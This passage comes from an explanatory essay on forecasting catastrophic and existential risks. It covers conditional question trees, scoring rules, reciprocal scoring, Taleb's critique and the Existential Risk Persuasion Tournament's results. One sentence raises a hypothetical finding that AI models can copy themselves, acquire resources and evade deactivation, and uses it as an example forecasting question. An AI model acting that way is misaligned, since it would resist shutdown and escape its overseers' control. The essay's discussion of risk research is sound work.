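On this reading, the risk of catastrophe if AI passes the test is 0.45 × 20% + 0.55 × 8% = 13.4%. If AI fails, it is 0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 1% = 1.4%. The overall risk is halfway between the two, at 7.4%. So in 2030, forty years before the final deadline, a forecaster with these beliefs would nearly double the estimate if AI passed or cut it by four-fifths if AI failed.

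For contrast, Karger and colleagues draw a second tree that starts with whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series. The risk of an AI catastrophe is about 9% whether they win or lose, so the question is useless. (Nobody could consistently believe both trees, since the chance of fast growth is 27.5% in the first and 15% in the second.)

To compare possible questions, they propose an Evidence Ratio. Let X be the catastrophe, A the earlier event, and SD the standard deviation of the forecasters' answers, which measures how much they disagree:

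Evidence Ratio = |mean *p*(X given A) − mean *p*(X given not A)| ÷ (ε + average of the two SDs).

The small number ε prevents division by zero. In the AI example, the top of the fraction is 12 percentage points. If the answers have standard deviations of 4 points on one branch and 2 on the other, the ratio is about 12/3 = 4. If the forecasters disagree four times as much, the ratio falls to about 1.

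This formula doesn't account for how likely A is, so the attack on Tokyo could get an excellent score. It also rewards agreement, even among forecasters who agree because they share the same wrong theory.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a different measure when it tried the method. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 specialists in AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person which events would substantially change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The researchers then chose 13 questions for a longer survey, partly based on these quick answers, and later added two more. They compared the results with popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold.

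Their measure of a question's value is the percentage by which you expect its answer to reduce your uncertainty about extinction, measured as your expected penalty under the logarithmic score. The programming test in the invented tree would reduce that penalty from 0.264 to 0.234, so its value is about 11%. Unlike the Evidence Ratio, this measure gives a low value to questions about events that almost certainly won't happen, unless those events would change your mind enormously.

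Among questions with answers due by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among those due from 2050 to 2070, the new ones were eleven times as informative, but this could more easily be chance (p = 0.10). But the new 2030 questions still removed only about 1.2% of the superforecasters' uncertainty on average. The figure was 0.6% for a separate group of specialists, who put the risk of extinction at 17% on average, compared with the superforecasters' 0.25%. The specialists expected to learn much more from questions about 2050 and 2070, which is a serious problem for a method that relies on early warnings.

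The rankings also depended heavily on individuals. The best 2030 question for both groups was whether AI systems would prevent large numbers of people from voting, moving freely or using their money, among other things. It scored 3.6% with the superforecasters, but one of the eight accounted for most of that. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance and would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Their score was 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%.

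The estimates of extinction risk weren't very stable either. Between the main survey in July 2023 and a follow-up in 2024, one superforecaster moved from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%. Those changes are larger than most of the questions would have caused. McCaslin and colleagues warn readers not to put much weight on the rankings. They hope to check from 2030 whether people change their minds as they said they would, though that won't show whether they were right to change them.

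### Practice in simulated worlds

Researchers can also get more evidence by using a world they can run again. At the time of the interview, Tetlock was studying judgments about what would have happened if history had gone differently. No one can check such claims in the real world, so he used the strategy game Civilization V. IARPA paid for the research. Karger and colleagues put the cost of FOCUS, IARPA's programme on this subject, at tens of millions of dollars between 2018 and 2021.

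The forecasters watched artificial players compete in the game. They could see the whole board and the full record of events, and then judged what would have happened if something had been different at, say, turn 100. The organisers knew the true answer and could score the forecasters' judgments. IARPA didn't allow Tetlock's team to use machine learning, read the game's code or run the alternative histories themselves, because intelligence analysts can't do these things with the real world.

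Tetlock thought the game resembled real history because many causes interact, some moves are nearly impossible to reverse, and chance plays an unknown part. His early impression was that some expert players forecast badly, while some people who knew little about the game did reasonably well with simple statistical rules. He guessed that the best forecasters would combine strategic sense with statistics and some doubt about their own strategic sense.

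Simulations are especially useful for judging rare catastrophes because researchers can run them millions of times. An event with a chance of one in 100,000 should happen about 100 times in ten million runs, so researchers can find out which forecasters can distinguish it from an event a hundred times rarer. Karger and colleagues want forecasters to use simulations to practise on probabilities below 1% and to learn to tell systems that correct themselves from systems that can run out of control.

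Tetlock said "the really big question" was whether skill at the game would carry over to the real world. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to train on the game or not, then compare how well the two groups forecast real events in unrelated subjects. Karger and colleagues admit that a century of research has shown how hard it is to produce large gains of this kind. Even a clear success would be measured on ordinary events, because only those happen often enough to score. Players also can't learn the real frequency of nuclear war from the game, because its designers chose how wars work in it.

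### Taleb's objection

Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, thinks the most important thing about a catastrophe is how bad it gets, which even a perfect probability would leave out. *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013) distinguishes "binaries", which are yes-or-no bets, from "vanilla" exposures, where the gain or loss can vary in size. Most real risks are vanilla, and extreme events affect them far more than they affect binaries. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) complains that researchers too often treat one as a substitute for the other.

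Suppose, for example, that there is a 1% chance that a pandemic next year kills more than a million people, and that death tolls above a million follow a power law. This means that the chance of exceeding a toll of *x* is proportional to *x*^−α. If the toll does pass a million, it averages α/(α − 1) million, ignoring the limit set by the world's population. That is 2 million if α is 2, and 5 million if α is 1.25. A forecast of 1% is correct in both cases, so it gives no information about this difference.

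Tournament organisers could also ask about larger tolls, but this would bring back the problem of scoring tiny probabilities. The chance of more than 100 million deaths is one in a million if α is 2 and about one in 32,000 if α is 1.25, and forecasters would have to distinguish between the two.

In 2022 Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo called superforecasting a "masquerade" that used sports-like tournaments to assess extreme risks. Tetlock and colleagues replied that assessing extreme risks was never the aim, and that IARPA had wanted, and got, better answers to short-term questions. They agreed that extreme risks need different methods, including forecasts of the whole range of outcomes and logarithmic scoring.

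Tetlock and colleagues also argue that their approach and Taleb's fit together, because any warning system has to trade missed disasters against false alarms. Better forecasters can catch the same share of disasters with fewer false alarms, while Taleb's arguments concern how many false alarms to accept. By their rough figures, superforecasters who want to catch half of all real threats will raise false alarms in 16% of the cases where there is no threat, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. To catch 99% of threats, superforecasters must accept false alarms in 90% of those cases, and ordinary forecasters in 96%. So forecasting skill helps less the more cautious a policymaker is, which supports Taleb more than Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge.

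The better argument from Tetlock and his colleagues is that nobody can take precautions against everything. Taleb and his co-authors concede that some warnings are frivolous, and want precaution only for a precise class of risks that could spread through a whole system. But someone still has to decide which warnings are plausible enough to act on, and Tetlock and his colleagues say this requires at least a rough probability. Otherwise anyone with a frightening enough story could stop genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider.

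That is a good reason to want probabilities for rare catastrophes, but it doesn't show that anyone can supply good ones. Tetlock and colleagues concede there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefits of their methods to fall toward zero as events get rarer. In 2022 nobody knew how quickly the benefits fall, because nobody had tested superforecasters on such risks. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock were about to start testing them, and the reply invited Taleb's side to take part.

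## From the 2019 proposal to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock were planning in 2022 had several features Tetlock had wished for in the 2019 interview. When Wiblin asked him for research ideas a listener could take on, Tetlock suggested "second generation" tournaments that would reward people for "creative questions, as well as accurate answers". He hoped good questions would show whether the world was on a path toward outcomes such as nuclear war or AI that upends the labour market.

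He also wanted forecasters to gain reputation by making other people more accurate, not only by having the best Brier score. He liked this about Bridgewater, a hedge fund known for its culture of blunt criticism.

Tetlock knew that it is hard to win support for forecasting tournaments. People hold beliefs partly to fit in, and an honest estimate can put someone at odds with both sides of a debate. Someone who studied the evidence might end up 72% confident that the UN climate panel's temperature projections for 2100 are right to within 0.3°C. Climate activists would complain that this person was slowing them down, and people who deny climate change would think the activists had fooled this person.

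Some people have good reasons to avoid honest forecasts. Tetlock told a story about an ice hockey coach whose team was losing a best-of-seven series by three games to one. When a reporter asked whether the team had a chance, the coach thought about it and answered "probably not". This was a mistake because his players needed confidence from him rather than a calibrated forecast.

Tetlock also said tournaments appeal to ambitious younger people without much power, while people who are already successful see them as risky. If he is right, a tournament that needs established specialists will have difficulty recruiting and keeping them.

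### Scoring explanations and unanswerable questions

In 2022, Karger and colleagues proposed ways to reward both good questions and helpful explanations. For questions, teams would first practice on games like Battleship, where researchers can calculate how good a team's questions are, and then move on to the conditional trees described in the previous section. For explanations, teams would try to change each other's forecasts and get credit only for changes that turned out to be improvements.

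They define an explanation's persuasiveness as the average, over everyone who reads it, of

(*p* − *y*)² − (*p*′ − *y*)²,

where *p* is the reader's probability beforehand, *p*′ is the probability afterwards, and *y* is the outcome (1 or 0). This is simply the improvement in the reader's Brier score.

An author whose explanation moves a reader from 30% to 50% gains 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24 if the event happens and loses 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16 if it doesn't. If the true probability is 40%, the gains and losses cancel out on average, because the reader has gone from ten points too low to ten points too high. The author would have done better to move the reader only to 40%, so exaggerating doesn't help here as it often does in an ordinary debate.

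This only works once people know the outcome, so it can't reward a good explanation of the risk of human extinction by 2100. For such questions Karger and colleagues recommend reciprocal scoring:

1. Take forecasters with excellent track records and divide them at random into two teams.
2. Ask each forecaster to predict the median forecast of the other team.
3. Score the forecasters by how close they get, using the squared distance.

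Forecasters then get feedback within days, even on questions about the next century.

One worry is that everyone will settle on an easy answer. In an example from the report, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize if their answers match. They can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Any of these can become the agreed answer, because nobody gains by being the only one to change. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, they can match her only by doing it too. This is one reason Karger and colleagues want superforecasters, who have reputations to protect.

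They also give a more general model. Each forecaster makes a noisy estimate of the true answer θ. The estimate is right on average, and it gets more precise with more effort *e*. A forecaster who answers *f* receives

*U* = −α(*f* − θ)² − π(*f* − *m*)² − *C*(*e*),

where *m* is the average answer of the others, α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth, π is the size of the prize for matching the others, and *C*(*e*) is the cost of the effort. The best *f* is a weighted average of the forecaster's best guesses about θ and *m*. Since everybody's estimates are centred on θ, both guesses equal the forecaster's own estimate, and the best strategy is to report it honestly. A bigger prize makes people work harder.

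This assumes that the estimates are right on average. If all the forecasters share a misconception, their estimates are centred on θ + *b*, where *b* is the shared error. They will still report honestly, but a bigger prize will only make their estimates more precise, not correct the error. Karger and colleagues admit that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions". They call reciprocal scoring a silver standard, and want researchers to trust it only if it reduces noise or bias, or helps to predict real outcomes. In an earlier study by Karger, Tetlock and others, people who predicted each other's forecasts were often as accurate as people who predicted events directly, but the study used short-term questions.

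### The tournament and its estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how better forecasts can improve important decisions, tried out much of this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Karger is the institute's research director, and Tetlock co-wrote the main paper on the results. The 2019 interview doesn't mention the institute or the XPT.

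Eighty superforecasters and 89 specialists went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The 172 questions covered AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, with time horizons from the next couple of years to the end of the century. The institute offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and predicted other participants' forecasts well.

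It defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. These are the median probabilities for 2100:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The totals are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and readers quoted most of the other figures in the discussion below it. The specialists' 3% for AI is from a machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site.

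In percentage points, the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. But the ratios were similar. Specialists gave extinction by nuclear war more than seven times the superforecasters' probability, and extinction by AI about eight times. People who worried more about one danger also tended to worry more about the others, which suggests that they disagreed partly about how fragile the world is, and not just about AI.

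Readers of the announcement had serious doubts about who took part. About 42% of the specialists had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists tend to take AI risk very seriously, so this probably raised the specialists' estimates, but it can't fully explain them. The nuclear specialists' estimate of 0.55% is more than five times the 0.1% that Toby Ord, a philosopher and prominent effective altruist, gave in *The Precipice* for existential catastrophe from nuclear war over roughly the next century. Karger also said, in episode *#200* by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), that the specialists' estimate of total extinction risk was roughly in line with earlier surveys of experts.

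Many specialists also left. One commenter noted dropout rates of 51% for specialists and 19% for superforecasters, which would leave about 44 specialists and 65 superforecasters at the end. The commenter suspected that specialists who join such a strange project are unusually open to strange ideas, including arguments about extinction. That is plausible, but checking it would take personality tests. The dropout rates fit Tetlock's view that established people dislike tournaments, but the workload alone may explain them. One participant noted spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, and superforecasters are used to that kind of work.

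The wording of the questions may matter more than any of this. In a separate survey of the public, the institute found that asking about extinction in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages lowered the answers by a factor of about a million. An employee replied in a personal capacity that specialists already had considered views and that superforecasters are more fluent in probabilities, so the effect on them was probably smaller. But even if odds lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of only 1,000, their 1% chance of extinction would become 1 in 100,000. Karger says that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events.

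### Four months of argument

Participants had four months and a financial incentive to change each other's minds, but they mostly failed. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if people were methodically weighing clues about the distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of an embarrassing score. They point out that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried the others were.

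The extreme forecasts are weak evidence of bias, because someone who had correctly spotted a distant danger would also give unusual long-range forecasts and ordinary short-range ones. The mistake about other people's views is stronger evidence, because the researchers could check it. It may also help explain why participants who were good at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. But none of this explains why the superforecasters didn't change their forecasts either.

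Some participants blamed the format, which had them debate in written comment threads. One recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback and having a dozen teammates, most with anonymous usernames. Another had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in depth.

The institute later ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people who disagree, which allowed much deeper discussion. Some of its 22 participants put the existential risk from AI by 2100 at about 25%, and others put it at about 0.1%. They each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger thinks they largely understood each other's arguments by the end, but their estimates barely converged. Critics could say that 1,000 hours would have worked, but Karger sees no evidence for this, and settling arguments that way would be expensive.

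The institute also looked for questions about events by 2030 whose answers would bring the two sides closer. Even the best one it found would be expected to close only about one point of the 25-point gap.

For example, an independent evaluator such as METR might conclude that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The sceptics said this finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but they thought it had only about a 1% chance of occurring. To be consistent, they would have to lower their estimate to about 0.09% if the evaluator didn't reach that conclusion. They therefore expected to learn almost nothing by waiting for the result, although the concerned group considered this one of the most informative questions.

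The two sides agreed on a surprising amount. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that AI will outperform human thinking in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of an AI disaster over the next 1,000 years at 30% and the concerned group at 40%, using a broader definition that includes losing half the world's population along with a large drop in wellbeing. They disagreed largely about timing, though Karger also found evidence of deeper differences in worldview, for instance about how well regulators respond to new threats.

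### The first scored questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had expected superforecasters to predict better than specialists.

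Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, "predict no change" and "continue the current trend", partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat "predict no change" but not "continue the current trend".

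Almost everyone underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. MATH consists of competition math problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long texts.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
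| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Likelihood ratios are one way to compare the groups. The specialists gave each of the four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters' probability. The four questions are far from independent, because a general speed-up in AI would raise all four results together. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. If the results reflect a single surprise, the evidence favours the specialists by a factor of only about 2 to 4.

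The specialists were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. The specialists' accuracy relative to the superforecasters differed between AI and climate technology because they expected faster technological change in both cases.

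The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose views of long-term risk deserve more trust. But the correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The test isn't very powerful, because it had only 38 questions and the groups differed little in skill. Still, the result weakens the case for the lower estimates from people who were good at predicting other participants' forecasts. Karger and colleagues wanted to check reciprocal scoring against real outcomes, and so far the people who were best at predicting real outcomes don't have lower estimates.

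Later forecasts of AI progress had the same problem. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd's own figures for the end of 2026, which assumed that existing trends would continue, were also too low.

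Daniel Kokotajlo, who supplied some of Wiblin's questions in 2019, made the opposite mistake when he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they revised to about 75% in July. The scenario was still closer than the predictions of people who expected AI to advance very slowly.

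Superforecasters' record on AI is a good reason to distrust their forecasts of what AI will soon be able to do. It is a weaker reason to reject their low estimates of extinction risk, because people can expect powerful AI and still think humanity will survive it, as the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration did.

The next large batch of XPT questions can be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. The institute will also be able to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views of existential risk from everyone else.
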